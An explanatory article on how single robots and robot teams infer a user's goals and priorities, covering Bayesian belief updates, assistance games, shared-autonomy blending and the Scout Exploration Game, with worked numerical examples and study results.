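# How robot teams infer a user's goals through interaction

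## Background: several robots and a goal that only the user knows

In robotics, goal inference means working out what a person wants from the commands they give, the plans they approve or refuse, and the corrections they make along the way. When one user looks after several robots at once, the user cannot steer every robot, so the robots must choose most of their own movements. To choose well, they need to know the mission's purpose.

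*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses a computer game, the Scout Exploration Game, in which three robot scouts have to find a safe path across ground where there may be bombs. On the way they can also inspect suspicious wiring, map unseen terrain and salvage useful material, all of which takes time. Only the user, who is at a safe distance, knows whether speed or one of these other goals matters most. A scout that stops to trace a loop of wires wastes time if the user cares most about speed, but it should stop if the user cares most about inspecting bombs. The game gives the user four percentages, called value weights, which measure how much each goal matters to the user and add up to 1.

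### Why the user cannot just write the goal down

In that game, someone could have typed the four numbers directly into the scouts, but real missions seldom allow this. Yuan and colleagues argue that people's needs vary too much for a programmer to code them all beforehand, and that a person and a machine may represent a goal so differently that it is hard to transfer from one to the other. A rescue coordinator, for example, doesn't have the number 0.35 in mind for mapping. Priorities also change, such as when a team sent to map a tunnel spots a survivor on camera.

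People also have trouble saying what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a vacuum robot from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If the robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The scouts' designer could make the same mistake by rewarding every bomb inspection without excluding repeat visits to the same bomb.

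A designer still has to list the goals the user might have before the robots can infer which one the user has. If the user cares most about getting all three scouts back, and that goal is not among the four on their list, the scouts will never discover it.

### From the joystick to full autonomy

How much a robot has to infer depends on how much the user leaves to it. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 195 robotics papers, places shared autonomy between manual remote control and full autonomy. Supervised autonomy falls between shared and full autonomy. It developed from what Ferrell and Sheridan called supervisory control, in which a person issues goals and a lower-level routine carries them out. Supervisory control was intended for conditions such as long signal delays.

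Direct remote control is at the near end of the scale. *Marching towards Mars* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a July 2025 session in which the astronaut Jonny Kim controlled Bert, a small four-legged robot on a mock Martian site in Germany, from the International Space Station. He watched through Bert's camera and drove it through a cave with a joystick. A robot under direct control doesn't need to infer the user's goal, because it turns left when the user pushes the stick left, whatever the reason.

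In shared autonomy, the person and the robot both contribute to each movement. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) had 18 people use a joystick to control a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm detected the objects on a table and estimated which one the user was reaching for. It then combined the user's command with its own motion toward that object, giving its own motion more weight as its confidence rose. The user's goal here is a target object, such as a particular bottle, and the robot has seconds to infer it.

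Under supervised autonomy, the robots act on their own while the user directs, approves or corrects them without steering each movement. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, pushed contestants toward this arrangement in its Subterranean Challenge, a search contest in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) explains that only one person could communicate with the robots once they had entered the course. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, report that their fleet completed the hour-long final run with five interventions from that person. Those robots had no priorities to infer because the contest fixed the goal in advance, awarding one point for each hidden object that a team correctly identified and located to within five metres. Without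 such a scoring rule, they would have had to infer the user's priorities. A supervised robot, such as any of the three scouts, chooses among many plans that the user has never seen. To choose as the user would, it needs the trade-offs behind the user's orders, such as whether a second look at a side passage is worth ten minutes.

At the far end, the user sets the goal once and the robots do the rest. NASA's CADRE mission will put three small rovers on the Moon with a single instruction, to work out among themselves how to explore a patch of ground. They will elect a leader, share out the tasks and replan when one of them runs low on charge. *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (Kanjumba, 2026) stresses that nobody will approve each turn. Kanjumba gives the launch as late 2026, but Astrospace.it's *La missione IM* now puts the lander's flight in 2027. People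 will still give some direction. *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon* (Rabideau, Russino and colleagues, 2025) describes exploration "with only high-level input from humans". The rovers do not have to infer what their users want, which suits a goal as easy to state as mapping a patch of ground much better than it suits work at a bomb site.

In real systems, the level of autonomy changes within a single mission. Kim sent another four-legged robot, Spot, to find sample containers by itself within minutes of driving other robots by hand. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran 16 field missions with a system that offered everything from teleoperation to full autonomy. When human operators took part, the team spent 70% of mission time in "directed autonomy", in which the robots divided the work among themselves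 and the operator could assign a task or mark a region as a priority. Operators set waypoints to send robots toward promising areas, and also stepped in to get robots through places where they tended to fail. This complicates goal inference because the same waypoint can mean "this area matters" or "you are about to get stuck". A robot that treats every waypoint as evidence about priorities will learn preferences the operator does not have.

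Placing autonomy on a single line simplifies it in other ways too. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a literature review, separates six forms of autonomy, one of which concerns human involvement before the robot starts running. Research is also spread unevenly along the line. Hagenow and colleagues counted 49 papers on assistive robots and only 7 on multi-robot systems, so designers of robot teams borrow many tools from work on one person and one machine.

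### Rewards, choices and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for what the user prefers. The simplest kind for the scouts is a weighted sum. Score a plan on each of the four goals, multiply each score $f$ by that goal's value weight $w$, and add:

$$R(\text{plan}) = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + w_3 f_3 + w_4 f_4$$

Suppose a scout can go straight ahead or make a detour past a suspicious circuit. Going straight scores 1 for speed and 0 for bomb inspection, while the detour scores 0 for speed and 1 for bomb inspection. Both routes score 0 for mapping and salvage. For a user who puts a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.1 on each other goal, going straight has a weighted total of 0.7 and the detour has 0.1. For a user who puts the 0.7 on bomb inspection instead, the totals are reversed.

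Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this process. Ng and Russell (2000), quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, define it as determining the reward function that someone's behaviour optimises, given measurements of that behaviour over time. Suppose the scouts have a recording of a user who took the detour. If that user chose perfectly, bombs mattered to them at least as much as speed. Weights of 0.7 for bombs and 0.1 for speed fit the recording, but so do 0.3 and 0.2. Many rewards generally fit the same behaviour, and early methods picked one by a rule of thumb.

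People also slip. They misread the map or press the wrong button, so one choice should not rule anything out for good. The Boltzmann model allows for this by treating the user as mostly rational, more likely to pick a better option but never certain to:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the user picks option $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the user picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the user becomes almost certain to pick the best option. A user who puts 0.7 on bombs gains 0.6 by choosing the detour over the straight path. With $\beta = 5$ that user takes the detour about 95% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ about 65%.

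The Boltzmann model leads from weights to choices, and Bayes' rule leads back. The robots hold a belief, meaning a probability for each goal the user might have. After every choice they multiply each probability by how likely that choice would be if that goal were the true one, then rescale so that the total is 1 again:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{choice}) \propto P(\text{choice} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

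Suppose the scouts start at 50% for "speed first" and 50% for "bombs first", and the user picks the detour. With $\beta = 5$, the belief in "bombs first" jumps to 95%. With $\beta = 1$, it reaches 65%, and a second identical choice raises it only to 77%. The results differ because $\beta$ is the designer's guess about how reliable the user is. If the designer sets it too high, the scouts become almost certain after one stray click, and if too low, the user has to keep repeating the same answer.

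The scouts are uncertain about the map as well as the user's goal, because they cannot tell what an area contains until they get close. The standard model for acting under this kind of uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the robot keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and updates it after each observation. It chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects, including the benefit of any information they reveal.

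Move the circuit into a dark side passage, then, with only a 30% chance that it is there at all. Scouts that are 95% sure of "bombs first" expect a weight of about 0.67 on bombs and 0.13 on speed. The detour is worth 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.20, against 0.13 for going straight on, and they turn off to look. Scouts that are 65% sure expect weights of 0.49 and 0.31, which makes the detour worth 0.15 against 0.31, and they carry on. So one click from the user, under two settings of $\beta$, sends the team two different ways. If a scout could glance into the passage before committing itself, the glance would be worth up to 0.09 to the surer team and 0.05 to the less sure one, and a POMDP planner would weigh that gain against the time the glance takes. (Planning with average weights works here because the reward is a weighted sum and doubts about the ground are independent of doubts about the user. Yuan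 and colleagues use the same shortcut.)

### The assistance game

In all of this the user acts and the robots draw conclusions. The assistance game makes the user a player too, one who may choose an action for what the robots will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and defined it by these parts:

| Part | Symbol | In the scouts' case |
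|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | The map, the scouts' positions, the work done |
| User's actions | $A^H$ | Accepting or rejecting plans |
| Robots' actions | $A^R$ | Moving and making proposals |
| Transition rule | $T$ | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both sides' actions |
| Hidden parameter | $\theta$ | The four value weights |
| Shared reward | $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The weighted sum of progress on the four goals |
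| Starting distribution | $P_0$ | The probabilities of the possible maps and weights |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | How much a later reward counts beside an earlier one |

A game begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$. Only the user sees $\theta$, but both sides know the probabilities behind the draw. At every step, both sides see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and collect the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the players can play optimally even if the robot remembers only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, which is why belief gets so much attention in this field.

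The scouts fit the definition only loosely. The definition is for one robot, and the three scouts count as one player only because Yuan and colleagues give them a single shared belief. Under the definition, both players also see the whole state, but much of the scouts' map is hidden from everyone at the start.

One difference between learning from recorded demonstrations and an assistance game is the goal the robot ends up pursuing. A robot that watches someone head for the kitchen every morning can infer that the person wants coffee. If it simply adopts the reward it has inferred, it will try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's fixed aim is to maximize the person's reward, so it brings the person a cup.

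The robot also has to interpret the person's behaviour differently. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator did the task as efficiently as possible, as though no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this is a poor way to teach. Someone helping a robot learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. This is an inefficient way to make coffee, but in an assistance game it can still be the best choice, because the person also benefits when the robot learns.

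For a team in the field, timing may matter most. Recordings have to be made before the mission, and expert data can be expensive or impossible to collect in military and medical settings. The scouts instead get a few replies from their current user about the current mission, and have to act on them before it ends.

The definition assumes that the hidden parameter $\theta$ is drawn once and that the user's priorities stay fixed until the game ends. This fits a bomb site badly, because priorities there can shift, which is one reason for not programming the goal in advance. Robots that assume a fixed $\theta$ will mistake a real change of mind for an error, or for evidence about weights the user has held all along.

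## Inferring a target from the user's controls, for one robot and for several

A user's push on a joystick helps show where they want the robot to go, even before they explain why. The usual methods for inferring this target suit a single robot arm, but several of their assumptions fail for three scout robots.

### One arm and two objects

Suppose a user is steering a robot arm towards one of two objects, A and B. Many times a second, the robot's software lists the objects the user might want and calculates how likely the user's latest control input would be if each one were the target. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each object is the target, and gives more help as one object becomes more probable.

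Start the belief at 0.5 for each object, and let every push be three times likelier if the user wants A. One push makes the odds 3 to 1, so the belief in A rises to 0.75. A second push makes them 9 to 1, or 0.9. Entropy measures how much doubt remains:

$$H = -\sum_g b(g)\,\log_2 b(g)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the probability of object $g$. Entropy is 1 bit when two objects are equally likely and 0 when one object has probability 1.

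| Pushes so far | Belief in A | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

In a real system the factor of three comes from a model of the user. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) give each push a probability that falls exponentially with the effort it wastes, compared with the best push towards that object. A push that wastes 1.1 more units of effort if the target is B than if it is A is three times as likely under A, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3. This is the Boltzmann model again, with the rationality parameter included in the units of effort. Each step counts as a fixed amount of effort far from an object and less close to it. The belief therefore follows the user's progress when the hand is far from the objects, and drifts towards whichever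 object the hand stays beside when it is close.

The software has to distinguish the user's pushes from the robot's own movements. After one push, A becomes the more likely target and the robot starts moving towards it. If the software counts this movement as a second push, its belief in A rises to 0.9 even though the user has done nothing more. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by updating the belief only on the user's input.

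They also assume that the user's goal stays fixed. In the example, a push towards B cancels one push towards A, so a user who changes their mind after six pushes towards A needs six towards B to make the two targets equally likely again. Designers can give old evidence less weight, but then one careless push counts for more.

### Mixing the two commands

Once the robot has a belief, it still has to combine its own command with the user's. The commonest method is blending, which *SAPS* (2026) traces to work by Dragan and Srinivasa:

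$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

The share $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Belsare and colleagues cap their arm's confidence-based share at 0.8, so the user always keeps some control. *SAPS* also tries a fixed half-and-half mix and a share that depends on how closely the user's and robot's commands align in direction. *BlenDAgger* (2026) hands control back to the user when the robot is unsure, when the commands diverge, or when the user pushes hard.

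Blending takes little computation and often works, but Javdani and colleagues point out two weaknesses. It combines the user's and the robot's commands without checking the result, so if the user steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the average goes straight into it. Blending systems also tend to wait until they have settled on one object before they help. In their test on a feeding task, one such system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and was helping for only 31% of the time.

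Their alternative, which goes back to Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, plans over the whole belief. It treats the user's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP and picks the robot action $a$ with the lowest expected cost:

$$Q(b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

$Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now, given the position $x$ and the user's input $u$, and then helping perfectly towards object $g$. Using this cost assumes that the robot will know the true goal from the next step onwards, a shortcut called "hindsight optimisation". The problem is too hard to solve for smooth movement without this shortcut, which lets the arm respond 50 times a second.

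Suppose A and B are both ahead of the hand, one slightly to the left and the other equally far to the right. When each has a probability of 0.5, the sideways pulls cancel and the forward pulls add up, so the arm moves forward at once. After two pushes towards A, the probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so the sideways pull towards A is 0.8 of its full strength. A blending system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have given no help until the second push.

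People did not always like this early help. Ten people with robotics experience used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joystick less with hindsight optimisation, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, though the preference was not statistically significant. One said of the faster method, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Some users let the arm move mostly on its own and only nudged it, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it.

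The feeding task was harder. The user had to line up a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled only two directions of movement at a time. Among the 22 people whose data Javdani and colleagues analysed, hindsight optimisation was faster than both blending and the bare joystick, and people liked it more than blending. It also had a higher success rate than either, although the difference from blending was barely significant (p = 0.0498). Tipping the fork downwards was the slow part, and the robot could help with it before knowing the target because the movement is the same for every bite. Full autonomy was fastest, but it chose the bite itself, and one person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

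Early help seems worthwhile when the difficult part of a task is the same for every target. For an easy reach, the time saved may not make up for the user's loss of control.

### Using entropy to set the robot's share

*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses the belief's entropy to decide how much the robot does. The controller reads the direction of movement and the user's gaze on the screen, which an eye tracker records. It ignores rapid eye movements and fixations shorter than a tenth of a second. For each object, it multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the movement and the likelihood of the gaze. To damp noise, it then mixes the result with the old belief, giving the old belief a weight of 0.2. In the two-object example, a first push would raise the belief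 in A to 0.70 instead of 0.75.

Multiplying the likelihoods treats gaze and movement as independent evidence. If a push toward A and a glance at A are each three times as likely when the user wants A, together they raise the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.9 before any damping. But people tend to look where they are steering, so the two signals partly repeat each other and the resulting belief may be too strong. The paper describes the movement signal sometimes as the user's control input and sometimes as the arm's motion. The control input is the better choice for anyone copying the method, because the arm's motion includes the robot's own help.

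The controller divides the entropy by its maximum, so that the result $\hat{H}$ lies between 0 and 1. It then uses model predictive control, which means that it repeatedly plans a few steps ahead and replans as new information comes in. Each plan balances two aims. Staying near the position the user has commanded gets weight $\hat{H}$, and moving towards the likely objects gets weight $1-\hat{H}$. Leaving aside obstacles and speed limits, the arm heads for this point:

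$$p = \hat{H}\,p_{\text{user}} + (1-\hat{H})\sum_g b(g)\,p_g$$

In the two-object example, the robot's share is 0 at the start, 0.19 after one push and 0.53 after two, with no threshold at which the robot takes over. If there are six objects and the belief has narrowed to two, the robot's share is already 0.61, even though the two are equally likely, at 0.5 each. The robot then favours a point midway between them, where there may be nothing to pick up. This does little harm while the robot is far away, but once it is close, the user has to show which object they want.

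Twenty people used an Xbox gamepad to take three items in a set order from a container of six, twice with each of three control methods. One of the two comparison methods weighted its help by the distance to every object. The other left the user in control until the arm came close to a target, then took over. It had to know the target in advance.

| | Entropy-based | Takes over near a known target | Weights all objects by distance |
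|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item (seconds) | 4.40 | 11.22 | 24.70 |
| Path length (metres) | 0.47 | 0.84 | 2.37 |
| Joystick input (summed) | 19.70 | 49.76 | 108.12 |

Compared with the better rival, the new controller cut time by 61%, path length by 44% and input by 60%. It took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in a target. But users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly on any question, including how well the robot understood their intentions. Genua and colleagues did not test a plain joystick, so the study does not show how much the controller improved on unassisted control. They also left testing the controller without gaze to future work, so a team without eye trackers can't assume it would get the same figures.

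### From listed objects to missions

The wrist-camera system by Belsare and colleagues builds its own list of objects, whereas the methods so far need someone to supply one. An object detector counts the objects in view, a clustering algorithm groups the camera's 3D points into that many clusters, and the centre of each cluster becomes a possible target. The method is "zero-shot" because it needs no training on the scene or demonstrations of the task. It doesn't need to name the objects, but it relies on counting them correctly.

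Eighteen users moved two objects onto pedestals faster with the camera system than with the joystick alone. They were not much slower than with a comparison system that had the objects' exact positions, and the difference was within a 10.5% margin. In another task, a helper kept putting new bottles on the table. The camera system kept up with them and took about as long as the comparison system, but it still needed the objects' destinations in advance.

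Knowing the target also does not tell a robot what the user will do with the object. Someone who picks up an apple may want to put it on a plate or hand it to a colleague. *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) separates the action under way ("pick up the apple") from the mission it serves ("put the apple on the plate"). The researchers assembled 6,600 recordings of robots at work, labelled with 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions, and trained a model to write out both from images and text. At each moment, the model receives four recent images from each camera and a list of the actions already completed.

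The score measured how close in meaning the model's sentences were to the labels, with 1 for an exact match. The trained model scored 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions, while no untrained model scored above 0.581 for actions or 0.564 for missions. For actions and missions whose labels had never appeared in training, the trained model scored 0.726 and 0.717.

Much of the model's success comes from predicting what people usually do in such a scene, rather than from watching the user. This is useful, but it will mislead the robot when a user wants something unusual. Before an action began, with only the opening scene and the list of completed actions as input, the model scored 0.776 for both. When the action was 95% complete, it scored 0.855 and 0.849. The labels have a similar weakness, because they describe the purpose of the demonstration as an annotator would see it, and no operator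 confirmed them. AI models drafted them from the recordings and the original task instructions, and people checked about half of the recordings.

Jia and colleagues then tested the model on a real arm. The user began a task by hand, the model proposed a mission, and a second model continued the task once the user approved. Over five tasks with five trials each, users spent 34.6% less time in manual control than when OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the missions, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The robot was slower than a skilled user, so less manual control did not always mean a shorter task. The model also gives no reliable measure of its own confidence, so it can't be used to set the robot's share of control as an entropy-based controller does. Instead, the robot takes over only when the user approves the proposed mission.

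Even a mission of this kind ends when the apple is on the plate. It doesn't show how the user weighs trade-offs such as speed against bomb inspection. Robots have to learn those weights from the plans the user accepts and rejects.

### When the robot helps towards the wrong object

Belsare and colleagues designed one task to make ordinary shared autonomy fail. The target stood behind the gap between two other objects, and the comparison system included only the two in front as possible targets. As users steered towards the gap, the system kept pulling the arm towards one or the other of these objects. One user said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Users rated their frustration at 5.28 out of 7, compared with 1.61 with the joystick alone, and none of the 18 preferred the comparison system.

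Bayes' rule produces this kind of false confidence whenever the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose a push has a probability of 0.03 if the user wants A and 0.01 if they want B. The push is unlikely in both cases, but the update uses only the ratio, so the belief in A rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The probabilities of the listed objects must add up to 1, so every push towards an unlisted object counts in favour of some listed one.

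*Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes the same failure. The robot knew about a notepad and a roll of tape, and it mistook the user's first movements towards a drawer for a reach for the notepad. The mistake did no harm at first because the drawer and the notepad lay in roughly the same direction. When the paths diverged, the user and the robot pulled in different directions and the arm got stuck.

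One remedy is to check how well the best candidate goal explains the user's input, as well as how it compares with the other candidates. The method in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) reduces its help when no known goal fits, and can learn the missing goal later. In its user study, when the goal was missing from the list, ordinary blending made people work harder and end up further from what they wanted. The wrong help could still produce a smooth path because it overrode the small wobbles in the user's hand, so smoothness is a poor test of whether the help was right.

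Even when the robot's list of possible goals is complete, a user who changes their mind may be unable to redirect it. In simulations for *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), the joystick selected the goal while the robot was unsure and switched to fine control once the robot was confident. Simulated users who had first headed for the wrong cup could then no longer use the joystick to reach the right one. The researchers fixed this by changing the training so that the user's input could still alter the robot's belief about the goal.

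Users cannot see the robot's belief, so they usually find out that it is wrong when the arm resists them. In the feeding study, some users tried to correct a slightly misplaced fork, and the robot kept moving it back. The user and robot can also take turns overriding each other, which *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) calls "conflict for control". Designers can measure this conflict with the disagreement metric from *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), which is one minus the average cosine of the angle between the user's and robot's commands. It is 0 when the commands point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

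Whether a user can override a robot that is heading for the wrong object depends on the blending rule. Belsare and colleagues cap the robot's share of the combined command at 0.8, and at that cap a full push directly against the robot would lose, 0.2 to 0.8. The push also lowers the robot's share, because their confidence score includes how well the user's command agrees with the robot's. But agreement makes up only 0.3 of the score and closeness to the object makes up 0.7, so a user already beside the wrong object would have the most trouble steering away.

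Ideally, the user could spot the mistake before having to fight it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the arm take a slightly exaggerated path to show which of several neighbouring objects it is heading for. In its user studies, people understood the robot's belief better and needed less effort than with ordinary help. Some people still prefer no help at all. Three of the 18 users in the wrist-camera study preferred the plain joystick in every task, including the one where the comparison system knew every object's position.

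### Three scouts and 64 possibilities

If each of the three scouts has four passages to choose from, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways to assign them. If all are equally likely, the belief starts with 6 bits of entropy. If each push is again three times as likely under the right passage as under any other, three pushes raise the belief in one scout's passage from 0.25 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.9. Reaching 0.9 for all three scouts therefore takes nine pushes, and the probability that all three beliefs are right is then only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73.

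A designer can save memory by keeping a separate belief for each scout, which takes 12 numbers instead of 64. This works only if the scouts' targets are independent. If the user wants each scout in a different passage, only 24 of the 64 assignments are possible, and what the user does with one scout gives evidence about the others' targets. Once the belief that the first scout should go left reaches 0.9, the probability that the second should go left falls from 0.25 to 0.03. Separate beliefs don't capture this change, so two scouts may end up in the same passage.

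Javdani and colleagues tested a small case of this kind with one person and one robot. The person tied ribbons around four boxes while the robot stamped them, and they could not easily work on the same box at once. The robot inferred which box the person was reaching for and worked on another. People spent less time waiting and less time in collision with the robot than when it predicted a box once and committed to a plan, although results for total time were mixed. Scouts could use the same rule to spread out around the scout the user is driving.

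That person's hands were always in view, though. Hindsight optimisation never takes an action just to gather information, because it assumes that the user will supply some at every step. A user with one joystick and three scouts can drive only one at a time, so the other two get no input. The lack of input is hard to interpret, because the user may be happy with what a scout is doing or may not have looked at it for a minute. If the software treats no input as approval, it will become most confident in its guesses about the robots the user watches least.

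Wong and Seet, cited in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), show that supervising more robots raises the user's workload and can reduce their awareness of what is going on, while more automation may make them complacent. For groups of dozens, *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) reports that some researchers see mental load as the main bottleneck in conveying the user's intent. Research on inferring a goal from a user who commands a mixed team is at an early stage. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) presents a platform for recording how an operator works with ground and air robots in simulated rescues, but leaves the Bayesian inference to future work.

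Some systems ration the user's attention instead. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve robots. One stays on the floor and flags robots in trouble, and the other takes them over through a virtual-reality headset. Other methods calculate which robot to help next. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a scheduler by Cai and colleagues that requires each task's duration, and a scheme by Costen and colleagues in which robots bid for a person's time. For both, a designer must define what makes one robot's need greater than another's.

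### Learning which robot the user would choose

In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) learn which robot a user would choose to control. They have the user manage few enough robots to watch all at once, and record which one the user takes over at each moment. From these choices, a small neural network learns to score each robot's state. They model the user's choice with the Luce choice model, which is the Boltzmann formula with robots in place of actions, scores in place of rewards and the rationality parameter set to 1. When the fleet grows too large to watch, the software scores every robot and switches the user to the one with the highest score.

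The Luce model learns from comparisons between robots. If four robots have scores of 2, 1.5, 0 and 0, it predicts that the user will pick the first about 53% of the time and the second about 32%. A simpler method would label each robot at each moment as "taken over" or "left alone", and it would often label the second robot as doing fine when the user was busy with something more urgent. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated users in a navigation task built from the video game Doom. Both methods learned from four robots and then chose among twelve. The Luce model matched the simulated user's true first choice 79% of the time and the simpler method 32%. Random choice would match it about 8% of the time.

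Twelve people then did the task. Each first corrected a single robot, so that the robots could learn to imitate them, and then managed four robots to train the scoring model. Finally, they managed twelve robots with and without the model's help. In the assisted condition, the software moved them to a new robot every 15 time steps. The fleets earned significantly more reward with assistance, and users found the task easier (4.50 out of 7, against 2.92 without assistance). They also felt more successful (3.92 against 2.25), but after they saw their scores the gap shrank to 3.25 against 2.92 and was no longer significant. Even with assistance, the average user did not agree that they had guided the robots successfully.

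The model learned differences between users. It switched one user to robots near the finish, where that user's robots tended to fail, and another to robots near the health packs. An early version only highlighted the suggested robot and left the choice to the user, but people found this confusing and preferred automatic switching. There is little evidence from real robots. One of the researchers drove laps with three small wheeled robots, after training the model on two, and did better with assistance over five one-minute trials.

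The method has two limitations for a team like the scouts. First, it scores each robot independently. This suited the study, where every robot ran in its own copy of the environment, but if two scouts are blocking the same passage, helping one may free both, and the model cannot represent that. Second, automatic switching removes a source of evidence about the mission. When a user leaves two scouts alone to take over the one beside a suspicious circuit, that choice is some evidence of what they care about. When the software makes the choice, only the user's actions after the switch are informative.

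### Steering the group as a whole

Giving users fewer things to control also spares their attention. In the doctoral thesis *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Bernard (2025) lets one person steer a group of simulated drones with a handle that pushes back against the hand. The user can fly one drone while the others follow, move a virtual point that pulls a chosen set of drones along as if on springs, or control the group's centre to move, turn, spread or shrink the whole formation.

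Whichever the user chooses, the drones' software keeps them close enough and visible enough to one another to form a single network. The user can feel from the force on the handle when a movement is straining that network. This helps a user who cannot watch every drone, because a single sensation sums up the state of the group.

Twenty people tried each type of control with and without this feedback. With feedback, they were faster at flying a single drone to a series of targets. When pulling several drones, they felt more effective with it but were no faster. When steering the whole group over a hidden map, they uncovered more ground with it and found the controls more intuitive. In the single-drone task, the software also added its own corrections to the user's commands, but only when there was no feedback. Bernard thinks the freedom from these corrections probably explains the faster times.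 Each type of control was tested on a different task, so the results don't show which type is best.

The drones in these tests do not infer the user's goal, but group control would make such inference easier. If all three scouts must go down the same passage, the 64 possible assignments shrink to four, and three pushes are enough for a belief of 0.9. However, the scouts can then no longer search separate passages, which is a large part of the reason for sending three. Bernard demonstrates a compromise in a mission with eight drones. The user flies the whole group to the area, takes over a single drone to look for objectives, pulls several drones to them, and then brings the group home. A robot team inferring targets during such a mission would have to track which type of control was in use, since the same push of the handle can apply to one drone or to all eight.

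## Inferring priorities from accepted and rejected plans

Suppose a user approves a scout's detour to a suspicious circuit and later refuses a longer detour to a second one. Robots that assume the user has a single goal cannot explain both answers, because a user who cared only about speed would have refused the first detour and one who cared only about bombs would have approved the second. Robots can explain both answers if they assign a weight to each goal, such as 0.5 for speed and 0.3 for bombs. If the first detour lowers the speed score by 0.2 and raises the bomb score by 0.6, the weighted loss is 0.10 and the weighted gain is 0.18, so the user approves it. If the second lowers the speed score by 0.6 and raises the bomb score by 0.3, the loss is 0.30 and the gain is only 0.09, so the user refuses it.

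A single target is enough when an arm only has to fetch a bottle. The scouts need weights because almost every plan makes some progress on several goals, and more progress on one usually means less on another. Weights also stay useful for longer. Knowing that the user wants the left-hand passage doesn't help once the scouts have left it, but knowing that bombs matter more than salvage still helps in the next passage.

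A weighted sum assumes that the user trades goals at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.5 on speed and 0.3 on bombs, a loss of 0.3 on speed always cancels a gain of 0.5 on bombs, no matter how many circuits the scouts have inspected. No fixed set of weights describes a user who wants one circuit checked and then the fastest way out. This user accepts bomb detours until the first inspection and refuses them afterwards, so the robots' estimate of the weight on bombs rises and then falls, although the user's wishes never changed.

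In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty* (2026), the robots put their objectives in a strict order that depends on the context, which they work out by visiting landmarks. The smallest gain on the first objective outweighs any loss on the second. That may suit a safety rule, but it suits speed and mapping poorly, because most users would give up a little of one for a lot of the other. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) combines a fixed rule with learned weights. Its simulated robot had to reach one of two regions within ten seconds, and comparisons between five pairs of paths determined the weights. Reversing one of these comparisons changed how the robot carried out the task.

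How easily robots can learn weights depends on what the user can tell them. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that turns remarks in ordinary language into weights for its navigation goals. The three scouts get much less information because their user can only answer yes or no.

### The rules of the Scout Exploration Game

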